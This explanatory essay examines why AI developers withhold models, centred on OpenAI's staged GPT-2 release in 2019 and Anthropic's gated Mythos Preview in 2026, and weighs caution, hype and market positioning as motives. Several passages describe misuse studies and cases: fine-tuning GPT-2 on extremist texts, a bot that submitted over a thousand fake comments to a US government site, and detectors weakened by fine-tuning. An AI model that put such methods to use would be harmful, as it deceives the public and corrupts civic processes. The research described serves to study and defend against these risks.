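# When AI developers hold back models: what they did and how others read it, from GPT-2 to 2026

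## What it means to withhold a model, and three ways to read it

Since 2019, several AI developers have finished a model and then kept it from the public, for a few months or permanently. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but declined to release the full version for fear of malicious use. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, did much the same with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Observers disagreed about the motive both times. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some researchers in 2019 thought the decision a wise precaution and others a PR stunt. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026), Peter Swire, a security professor who had advised two US presidents, said Anthropic's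 announcement was a PR success "if nothing else".

Outsiders know that a developer refused a full release and what reason it gave, but they have to infer its motive. That inference depends first on what exactly the developer kept back.

### What a developer can hold back

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and copy it. Developers also hold the training code, the dataset, the test results and the technical know-how. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides what a release can include into access to the model itself, material that helps others analyse its risks (documentation of the data, evaluation results) and material that helps others rebuild it (training code, configuration settings, a paper on the method). Solaiman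 writes that developers may keep risk-analysis material private for reasons of consent, privacy or intellectual property, and replication material because of competition, intellectual property or misuse. Motives are therefore hard to infer, because a company worried about criminals and one worried about rivals will withhold the same code.

Developers can also describe how a model was built without letting people use it, or the reverse. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2's dataset, training code and weights but published a technical paper and a much smaller model, so outsiders knew roughly how to build GPT-2 but could not use it. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count (a rough measure of size), architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

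Solaiman proposes a gradient of six levels of access, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and the public may not know it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher belonged here, although both companies had announced them. Next comes gradual or staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step, watching for abuse and studying effects between steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months. Stability AI planned a similar release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, beginning with a version on its own servers, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

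Hosted access is further along. People type requests into a website or chat app, and the model stays on the developer's machines, as with the image generator Midjourney. An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to the model, which gives customers more room to build and experiment, while the developer can still monitor users and limit what they do. With a downloadable system, the developer releases the weights but keeps something else, such as the training data. With a fully open system, like the BLOOM language model that more than a thousand researchers built together, everything is released.

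In Solaiman's scheme, whether to admit everybody or only chosen users is a separate decision from whether to offer a model through hosting, an API or downloads. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through an API with gated access. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Gating works less well for downloads, since a recipient can pass the file on.

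Solaiman presents the gradient as a trade-off: the more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit it and the harder it is to control abuse. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot recall weights that others have already copied. Staged release fits the gradient a little awkwardly because it describes a schedule, while the other levels describe a degree of access. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and ended up available to download.

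Solaiman's survey of past releases found that developers closed or limited language models more often after GPT-2, and that large companies' powerful models tended to be closed. This could be because powerful models need more safeguards, or because large companies are the ones able to build such models and keep them to themselves.

### Signals, cheap and costly

An act is a signal when others infer from it something they cannot see, such as how much a company cares about safety. A developer that fears harm will say it held back its model out of concern, but so will a developer that only wants to look responsible. Such statements are usually called cheap talk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI, describes them as weak evidence of commitment because they can be made without giving anything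 up.

A costly signal is more informative. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) explains that a resolved sender sets itself apart by taking a step that an unresolved one would probably avoid because of the cost. The step must be worth taking for a sincere sender but not for a pretender, so a high cost alone is not enough.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI. It used four mechanisms that Quek had developed by extending an older scheme by the political scientist James Fearon. The mechanisms are defined by whether the sender bears a burden now or later, and whether that burden depends on what the sender does next.

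- Tying hands: the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word. CSET's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. A company can still break such a promise, but it has to do so in front of an audience.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the outset, whatever happens afterwards, as with large investments in facilities for testing AI.
- Installment costs: the sender pays in the future, again whatever happens, in one payment or a stream. CSET names sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. Sales that a developer forgoes month after month while a finished model sits idle fit here too, and the brief's authors put Anthropic's delay of its first Claude chatbot under this heading.
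- Reducible costs: the sender pays up front but can earn some of the money back, depending on its later conduct. Quek's illustration is a state that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive now and cut its losses if it does go to war as it threatened. CSET's AI example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect.

Real actions combine these. Quek points out that building a nuclear base abroad sinks the cost of construction and commits the builder to years of upkeep. A developer that withholds a model and publicly promises not to sell it until certain safeguards exist both loses revenue and ties its hands.

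CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. Read strictly, that leaves out sunk and installment costs, which the sender bears either way, and this matters for withheld models. Patell and Guest argue that such costs don't change what the sender will want to do later, so a pretender with enough to gain will bear them and wait. They are writing about states that might win overwhelming military superiority, which is worth far more than any product launch, so their argument only partly applies to companies. But if a dramatic refusal to release a model gains a company more in attention, investment or political standing than it loses in sales, a company with no particular concern for safety would refuse too, and even an expensive delay wouldn't show which companies care about safety. Patell and Guest also describe a problem they call type shift, in which the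 people in charge and their aims change, so a sincere decision about one model is limited evidence about the next.

Signals with small costs may not persuade anyone. Quek's experiments tested how credible people find each kind of signal. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose only when the cost was high. But reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low. The experiments come from international relations research, and CSET warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. If the result does hold for companies, withholding a model for a few weeks would persuade people about as much as a press release.

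CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that the choice involves how to reveal an ability and through which channel, as well as whether to reveal or conceal it. A developer that announces a model but refuses to release it partly reveals and partly conceals its abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic could have said nothing about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, so the announcements need their own explanation, apart from the reasons for holding the models back. OpenAI said it wanted to give AI researchers time to discuss the implications of such systems, and Anthropic said it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before similar abilities spread. A wish for publicity would explain the announcements equally well.

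### Caution, hype and positioning

The caution reading is that a developer withholds a model mainly to prevent harm. The software developer Simon Willison took this view of Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, though he had no access to the model himself. He found the security risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. The hype reading is that the developer mainly wants the model to seem powerful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sums up seven years of such episodes as "Scare, hype, release." The positioning reading is that the developer is mainly protecting or improving its place in the market or in politics. The business analyst Ben Thompson argues along these lines in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, where he predicts that Anthropic will restrict outside access to its models in the name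 of safety while it moves closer to end users with its own products.

These readings can all be partly true of the same decision. Thompson thinks that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons and that they also suit its business. The Decoder quotes Willison saying that "too dangerous to release" is a great way to build buzz, and in the same sentence he expects the caution to be warranted. Saying that a developer acted mainly for one reason is therefore a claim about whether it would still have held the model back without press attention, without competitors, or without real danger. Nobody can rerun the decision to find out, but we would expect somewhat different facts under each reading.

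| What to look at | Caution | Hype | Positioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears a cost | The developer gives up sales it could have made | The developer loses little, and attention makes up for it | Smaller customers and rivals lose out; valued accounts do not |
| Whether outsiders can check the claim | Independent testers get in and publish | Alarming claims come with little evidence | Officials and partners see evidence; rivals learn nothing they could copy |
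| What ends the hold | A safeguard, or evidence that the harm is unlikely | A product is ready to sell | A rival's launch, or a commercial or political deal |
| Who gets access meanwhile | People who can reduce the harm | People who will talk about the model | Large customers, investors and political allies |
| Timing and rivals' moves | The developer holds on while rivals ship, unless their models make the hold pointless | The announcement comes when the developer most needs attention | The hold starts or stops in step with a competitor |

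Most of these facts support more than one reading. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. This would be evidence that withholding cost Anthropic revenue, but it rests on the company's word. The length of the hold also depends on the starting date, since about two months passed between the public announcement and the sale of a guarded version. Any lost revenue must also be weighed against the gains from withholding. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity".

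A developer's claim that a model is dangerous is harder to check when outsiders can't test the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained in 2019 that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, published in 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport could not say for sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws while Anthropic kept it private. A developer can address this problem by giving an independent tester access. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and, Scientific American reports, saw it succeed at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time, though against targets with almost no defences. Such a result is evidence that the danger was not invented, but it is much weaker evidence that danger was the reason for the hold, since a company can exploit a real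 danger for publicity.

The condition for ending a hold is most informative when the developer states it beforehand, because the statement commits the developer. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that models of this class would need safeguards able to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the general release in June came with a mechanism that passed risky requests to a weaker model. This order of events supports reading the hold as caution, though Anthropic itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research*, a secondhand account of press reports, relays a theory outside the three readings: Mythos was expensive to run, and Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to offer it widely until it signed new supply deals.

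Who gets access in the meantime is ambiguous because the companies whose software most needs repair are often also the most valuable customers. Amazon, a launch partner for Mythos Preview, is also an investor in Anthropic and a major supplier of its computing. After an initial $100 million in free credits, Anthropic set the partners' price at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, two and a half times the price *Behold Mythos!* gives for Fable 5 two months later. A high price for a scarce product fits the positioning reading, but high running costs would also explain it.

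The timing of a release can also mislead. A developer that releases its model soon after a rival matches it may be responding to competition, but it may also be acting cautiously, since holding back prevents much less harm once others offer the same ability. In May 2019, OpenAI listed the likelihood and timing of replication by others among its reasons for releasing a larger version of GPT-2. The start of a hold is probably better evidence of motive than its end, especially when a developer stops selling while its competitors continue.

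All of this assumes that the developer chose to withhold the model, which was not always true in 2026. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the request of the US government, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In June, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. A hold that a government requests or orders is poor evidence of what the developer would have done on its own.

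## GPT-2: what OpenAI held back in 2019 and what it learned

GPT-2 continues text it is given. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, only to predict the next word. To get pages of acceptable quality, the researchers used only links from Reddit that had earned at least three points. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

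OpenAI reported that GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent without any training for those tasks, though well below the level of specialised systems. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7 percent, against a previous record of 63.7 and a human score above 92. Given an opening paragraph, it could write a page or more of coherent prose in the same style, but it also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that about half its attempts were reasonable on topics discussed a lot on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and that it did worse on technical subjects. The company said it had chosen the samples in its announcement by hand.

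### Why OpenAI kept the model back

In its announcement of 14 February 2019, OpenAI said it could foresee people using GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce fake or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing messages. People were already doing all of this by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that GPT-2 would make it cheap to do in bulk, so it published only the smallest version of the model.

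OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish their own version, but that withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and allow time for discussion. OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, and it did.

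OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model is weak evidence of its motives. OpenAI gave up no sales, because it had nothing to sell. In a comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI (2024) called the programming interface it launched in 2020 its first product. The announcement also brought attention. It ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, and according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, OpenAI let a few news outlets try a demonstration version. This doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere, but a company that only wanted publicity could have made the same decision. OpenAI's actions over the next nine months are better evidence of its motives.

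### Four releases in nine months

The February announcement gave no schedule for releasing the larger models. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of its stance. By August, OpenAI was describing the whole process, including the February release, as staged. OpenAI seems to have developed the plan after it began withholding the models.

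| 2019 | Parameters | Label in early posts | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117M | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345M | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762M | A report on the release so far, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5B | A stronger detector, an updated report |

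The two sets of labels refer to the same models. OpenAI explained in the notes to its published code, *gpt-2*, that it had initially miscounted the parameters.

In May, OpenAI judged the 355M model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one, and thought that many groups could already train something similar. It listed the factors it had considered, among them how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how much human help that took, what people were already doing with the models, and how much demand there was for good uses. It said it was unsure about some of these factors and didn't explain how it weighed them, so outsiders couldn't tell from the list what would stop the next release.

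OpenAI shared the two largest models with research partners, an early case of gated access. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied its use for propaganda. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on detecting the output of fine-tuned models. The sharing agreement allowed only approved research. It required partners to send OpenAI an update every four weeks and any paper 30 days before submitting it. Safety was the only ground on which OpenAI could refuse permission to publish.

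*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) contains most of the results. OpenAI published the report in August and extended it in November. Its lead author, Irene Solaiman, later devised the gradient of access described above.

### How believable the text was

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain ran the first credibility study on the version of GPT-2 that was then public. They gave it the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* report on a seized North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. They then showed 500 people the opening paragraphs, followed by either one of the three fakes or the rest of the real article. Of those who read the real article, 83 percent found it credible, compared with 72 percent for the most credible fake and 58 percent for the least,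 according to their *Foreign Affairs* article, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. About a quarter of those who read the real story said they would share it on social media, and about the same share said so of the least credible fake.

When OpenAI released the 774M model in August, it cited the 72 and 83 percent figures but not the 58 percent one, and said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. The study used three texts selected from 20. Kreps and McCain argued that a real propagandist would also throw away the bad drafts, which is fair, but the study still measured GPT-2 at its best, with a human editor. It is weak evidence about automated spam, where nobody checks each message.

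In October, Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, a program removed advertisements and other stray text, and 200 people per model each read one story. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, and Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The 355M model averaged 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, although the full model's best stories did somewhat better. Many readers complained that they could not follow the story's logic, and some thought it was fake news, but none said that a machine had written it.

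OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason for releasing the full model in November. That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since the full model added little once the 774M model was public. But the same numbers are a reason to question the August release. The big jump in credibility came between the 355M and 774M models, and OpenAI released the 774M model before Kreps and McCain had measured that jump without hand-picking stories. Even in August, the report put hand-picked stories from the 355M model at about 66 percent credible and those from both larger models at around 75 percent. By this measure, the August release gave up most of what OpenAI was holding back, and withholding the full model for another three months protected very little.

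*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the peer-reviewed version of the research, found that people mostly could not tell GPT-2's text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. Kreps and McCain took little comfort from this. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they pointed out that Russian propagandists in 2016 had wanted to deepen existing divisions more than to convert anyone, and that a flood of fake text might make people stop listening to the news. The study was not wholly independent of OpenAI, since Miles Brundage worked there and the company provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement, though Kreps paid for the research herself.

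### Propaganda and detection

The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, asked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 for their purposes. They collected texts from four ideologies: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist magazines, and works by Lenin, Mao and others. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, meaning they trained it further on that small collection. Given the same opening phrase, each copy wrote in the vocabulary of its ideology, and software that sorts texts by topic could largely tell their outputs apart.

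The imitation had flaws. At one point the white supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because one killer's manifesto had summarised arguments against Christianity to rebut them. The researchers generated only about 50 prompted texts per copy and had not yet tested them on readers. Still, they had shown that the abuse was feasible, and their work gave no reason to think the full model was safer. OpenAI reported the finding in the same post in which it released that model.

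Detection was the other defence. If software could reliably spot GPT-2's text, websites could remove it. In May, OpenAI published a simple detector based on the frequency of words and word pairs. With the model's plainest settings, it was right 88 percent of the time on text from the smallest model and 74 percent on text from the largest. Guessing would score 50 percent. When the model could choose only from its 40 most likely next words, the detector was right 93 to 97 percent of the time. By November, OpenAI had a stronger detector that caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text.

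In August, OpenAI had written that a detector in real use would probably need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time. At 95 percent, most flagged posts could be human-written. If one post in a hundred comes from a machine, and the detector is equally accurate on human and machine text, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones. About five out of six flagged posts would come from people. At 99.9 percent, it would wrongly flag about ten.

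Detectors were also less accurate once someone had altered the model. OpenAI tried a cruder method, which uses GPT-2 to estimate how likely it is that GPT-2 wrote a text, and accuracy fell from about 84 to 76 percent after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury group saw a sharp drop in a small test of a detector from the Allen Institute for AI. But that detector almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a single network of accounts, that would be good grounds for suspicion.

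OpenAI released the full model even though its detection work had fallen well short of the 99.9 percent standard it had set out, which it had never made a condition of release. It argued that websites would need to combine detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an address. It also found that detectors trained on the largest model's output worked well on text from the smaller ones, while those trained on small models often failed on text from large ones, so publishing the full model would help people build detectors. OpenAI published its own detector as well, although Solaiman and colleagues conceded that this could help people evade detection.

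In February, OpenAI had also listed biased language among its concerns. When its researchers compared the two largest models on prompts about gender, race and religion, they found plenty of bias in both but no statistically significant difference between them. Bias therefore gave OpenAI no reason to release one and hold back the other.

### What OpenAI saw on the forums

OpenAI gathered the remaining evidence by watching people who might misuse the model. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and defence and intelligence officials. It sorted possible abusers into people with little skill, people able to build a tool such as a spam program, and well-funded groups with long-term aims, usually working for a state.

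It found people in the first two groups discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was sharing working malicious code. These people seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had died down by the second release in mid-May. In November, OpenAI reported some discussion of spam and phishing but no code, documentation or actual misuse, which it summed up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

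If the press coverage did cause the talk, OpenAI's announcement drew the attention of the people it was worried about. Releasing the small model quietly might have left the company with less to monitor. Talk on such forums still tends to follow product news. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which analysed posts from cybercrime forums, found that several kinds of discussion about AI changed after ChatGPT came out, although talk about image generators stayed fairly steady as new models appeared. The amount of talk is therefore a poor guide to the amount of abuse.

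OpenAI acknowledged some of the gaps in its monitoring. It could not describe its methods in detail, because naming the forums would make them less useful, so outsiders could not check the work. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but said it could not devote significant resources to state-backed groups. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), a paper on dangerous research, objected that such monitoring mostly finds public plans and public misuse. A competent group with something to hide would not discuss it on an open forum.

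### What the lack of misuse proves

By November, OpenAI had evidence both for and against releasing the full model. Fake stories fooled readers, extremists could adapt the model, and detectors were not good enough. In favour of release, the two largest models differed little, people were building useful tools with GPT-2, such as ones that complete code or correct grammar, and there was no visible misuse. The lack of visible misuse seems to have counted most. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI recalled that it had not observed significant misuse and that this "gave us the confidence to openly release the full model weights".

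But the forums could have been quiet because the hold kept a dangerous tool away from people who wanted it, because people there had no use for the tool and the hold was unnecessary, or because they were using one of the smaller models without telling anybody.

If the hold had been preventing a wave of abuse, some of it should have appeared once anyone could download the full model. About six months after that release, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper introducing GPT-3, reported that OpenAI had seen fewer experiments with misuse since the spring of 2019 and no successful ones. Professional threat analysts consulted by OpenAI had also noticed no difference in the operations of state-backed groups. They explained that nobody had convincingly shown that language models were better than existing ways of producing text, and that it was still hard to control what the models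 wrote about. This is the best evidence that GPT-2 was of little use to abusers in 2019 and 2020, and it doesn't depend entirely on forums.

It is still weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, as an experiment from the last days of October 2019 shows. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss trained GPT-2 further on real public comments and wrote a program that submitted the results to a US government website collecting opinions on a change to health insurance for poor people in Idaho. In four days the program submitted 1,001 comments, more than half of all the site received. Weiss then withdrew them. After some practice, 108 people who tried to tell the fake comments from real ones were right 49.6 percent of the time.

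Weiss used the 124M model, which OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish in February. Fairly serious abuse was therefore possible throughout the nine months with a model anyone could download. The website's operators had no means of detecting it, and forum monitoring would not have caught it unless Weiss had posted about it. This undermines the use of a lack of observed misuse as evidence of safety. It also undermines the idea that the hold was protecting the public, since withholding the larger models did nothing to prevent this particular attack.

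OpenAI's later experience suggests that it had also focused too much on political disinformation. People used GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers, so the company could see what they did with it. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model, often in ways it had not expected or had thought would be rare, such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. GPT-3 was far more capable than GPT-2, so this doesn't show that people were secretly misusing GPT-2 in the same ways. But OpenAI would have had trouble noticing if they had been, because a downloaded model sends no data back to its developer.

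Holding back the larger models probably prevented little harm between February and November 2019. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, Weiss needed only the smallest version, and nothing visibly changed after the full release. The decision was still not unreasonable, because OpenAI knew almost none of this in February and could not take the weights back once it had published them.

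The delay also had drawbacks. A case study by Newman, summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, mentions a doctor at Imperial College London who took only 24 hours to adapt the released model to write scientific abstracts, and could have done so much earlier without the delay. Newman also noted that withholding a model makes it harder for independent researchers to evaluate it. The partnerships only partly made up for this, since they reached four institutions on terms that OpenAI set.

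It is also unclear what result would have stopped the final release. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774M model could change its plan. The Middlebury finding did not change it, and OpenAI never said how bad a finding would have to be. By November other groups had released larger models, which removed much of the reason for holding GPT-2 back. OpenAI said it had continued anyway to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

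OpenAI later became more dismissive of its own caution, writing in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution relative to" its apparent power. It attributed this to an old assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can, would arrive in one sudden jump, so developers had to practise on weaker systems. Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left the company, objected on X that none of the decision had rested on that assumption, that OpenAI had shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. Nolan also quotes his worry that the new account would make people demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone holds a model back.

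The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's stated reason was misuse of this model, and its announcement did not depend on AGI arriving suddenly. But practice was also part of the purpose. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that anyone hoping to build AGI would need many past examples of how to handle risky research, and that where there were none, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". Practice can be worthwhile even if the model turns out to be fairly harmless, and by November 2019 it was the main remaining reason to go slowly.

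## GPT-2: how researchers, other laboratories and the press responded

Journalists reported in 2019 that OpenAI thought GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the company's announcement. Most people who heard about the model that year probably heard this description. Researchers then argued for months about whether OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention.

### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

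OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and that it was unsure of the decision. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, it had emailed its explanation to selected journalists beforehand, on the condition that they not publish before a set time. Such embargoes are routine, and this one is why so many stories came out together on 14 February. Half of the email was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. The Next Web thought OpenAI should have kept the two apart.

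Several outlets then shortened the explanation in nearly the same way. WIRED asserted the danger outright in its headline, *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*. The Independent and Gizmodo attributed the judgement to OpenAI. On 15 February The Independent ran Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), and Gizmodo's headline, *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, continued "That's Too Dangerous to Release". Nieman Lab put the phrase in quotation marks in *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019). TechCrunch's headline of 17 February, which Bailey recorded in *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good*, had "considered too dangerous to release" without naming who considered it so.

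At the time, Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator*, a short post on a site for software developers, attributed the phrase to "Wired's interpretation of OpenAI's statements". OpenAI's representatives also tried to correct the impression. They said they did not know that this model was dangerous but could not be sure it wasn't, and that their concern was with text generators in general.

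OpenAI's staff had still encouraged the alarm. In an interview with The Verge, Clark, its policy director, compared GPT-2 to the face-swapping software behind deepfakes, which people had used to make pornography of others without their consent. In The Verge's follow-up article, which survives as The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), Brundage called a full release "irreversible". "Too dangerous to release" was a fair summary of what OpenAI did, but it left out the company's doubts and the smaller model that anyone could download.

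The qualifications soon disappeared. On Changelog's podcast *Practical AI*, one speaker remembered WIRED's article as being about AI "too dangerous to release", though that was not its exact headline. By the time OpenAI published the full model in November, the press's shorthand had become a statement about what OpenAI believed. The security company Sophos (2019) wrote that GPT-2's creators had "initially deemed" it too dangerous to release. That month, in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) explained how the model worked and called one such headline "overwrought".

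### The charge that OpenAI wanted publicity

A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that most academic language researchers thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be keeping it secret to generate hype. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web paraphrased another AI researcher, Anima Anandkumar, as worrying less about AI-generated fake news than about fake news about AI. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* listed François Chollet, creator of the popular programming library Keras, among the critics, and pointed out that outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's results.

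The claim that GPT-2 was nothing special was only partly right. In Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that follows the episode through interviews, one critic mocks OpenAI for withholding a model that had beaten the previous record on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points of perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text and is roughly the number of equally likely words it would be choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The figure is correct, and the gain on that test was small. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, gives the scores as 17.48 for GPT-2 and 18.3 for the previous best, a model trained specially for the test.

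But Zelikman also gives results for LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use the context of a long passage to predict the next word. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on the test from 99 to 8.6, and people score between 1 and 2. Writing believable articles depends on keeping track of a long passage. So although GPT-2 used a known method at a larger scale, as its critics said, it was a big improvement in the ability that OpenAI was worried about.

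In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, examined the theory that OpenAI held the model back for publicity. According to this theory, news outlets would cover the research more if they could present AI as dangerous, and the coverage would make OpenAI's safety work look more valuable. Lowe added that OpenAI had clearly sought coverage, since it had given reporters access, and that as a non-profit it might receive more donations as a result. He admitted that outsiders couldn't know whether money and influence were the main motive. He believed OpenAI's account largely because he knew many of the people involved, a reason that carries little weight for anyone else.

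OpenAI's treatment of reporters is the best evidence from that period for the view that it was seeking hype. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, wrote on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had, and concluded, "Yes, they intentionally blew it up." The EFF made the same complaint and cited "Brace for the robot apocalypse" as an example of the resulting headlines. With little extra risk of misuse, OpenAI could have let a few language researchers try the model under the same embargo, and they could have told reporters how good it was and how it compared with earlier models. Wanting the public to know about the risk would explain why OpenAI briefed reporters, but not why it left out the people best able to check the claim.

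Even so, the fact that people made the accusation is little reason to believe it, because a completely sincere laboratory would probably have faced it too. Shevlane points out that the new abilities that make a model risky also make it impressive, so a laboratory that warns about its own model also seems to be claiming a breakthrough. University researchers already resented the attention that company laboratories got for similar work, and many therefore took OpenAI's warning as a bid for scientific credit.

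### Whether holding the model back made sense

Howard was one of the few people who tried to estimate how much protection withholding GPT-2 could offer. OpenAI had trained its predecessor on eight graphics processors (GPUs) in a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed that training it in a month would take 80 GPUs. A rented server with eight GPUs cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten of them would cost about $50,000. Trial and error might double that to $100,000. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight GPUs and a machine to put them in for about $20,000.

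He concluded from this that other organisations would need at least a couple of months to catch up, and he approved of the delay because it would give people time to prepare. But he thought withholding the model would not stop the people he feared most, such as a foreign government trying to swing an election, because they could easily find $100,000. It would also leave small organisations without the model they needed to study and detect fake text. Asked whether OpenAI should publish, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know."

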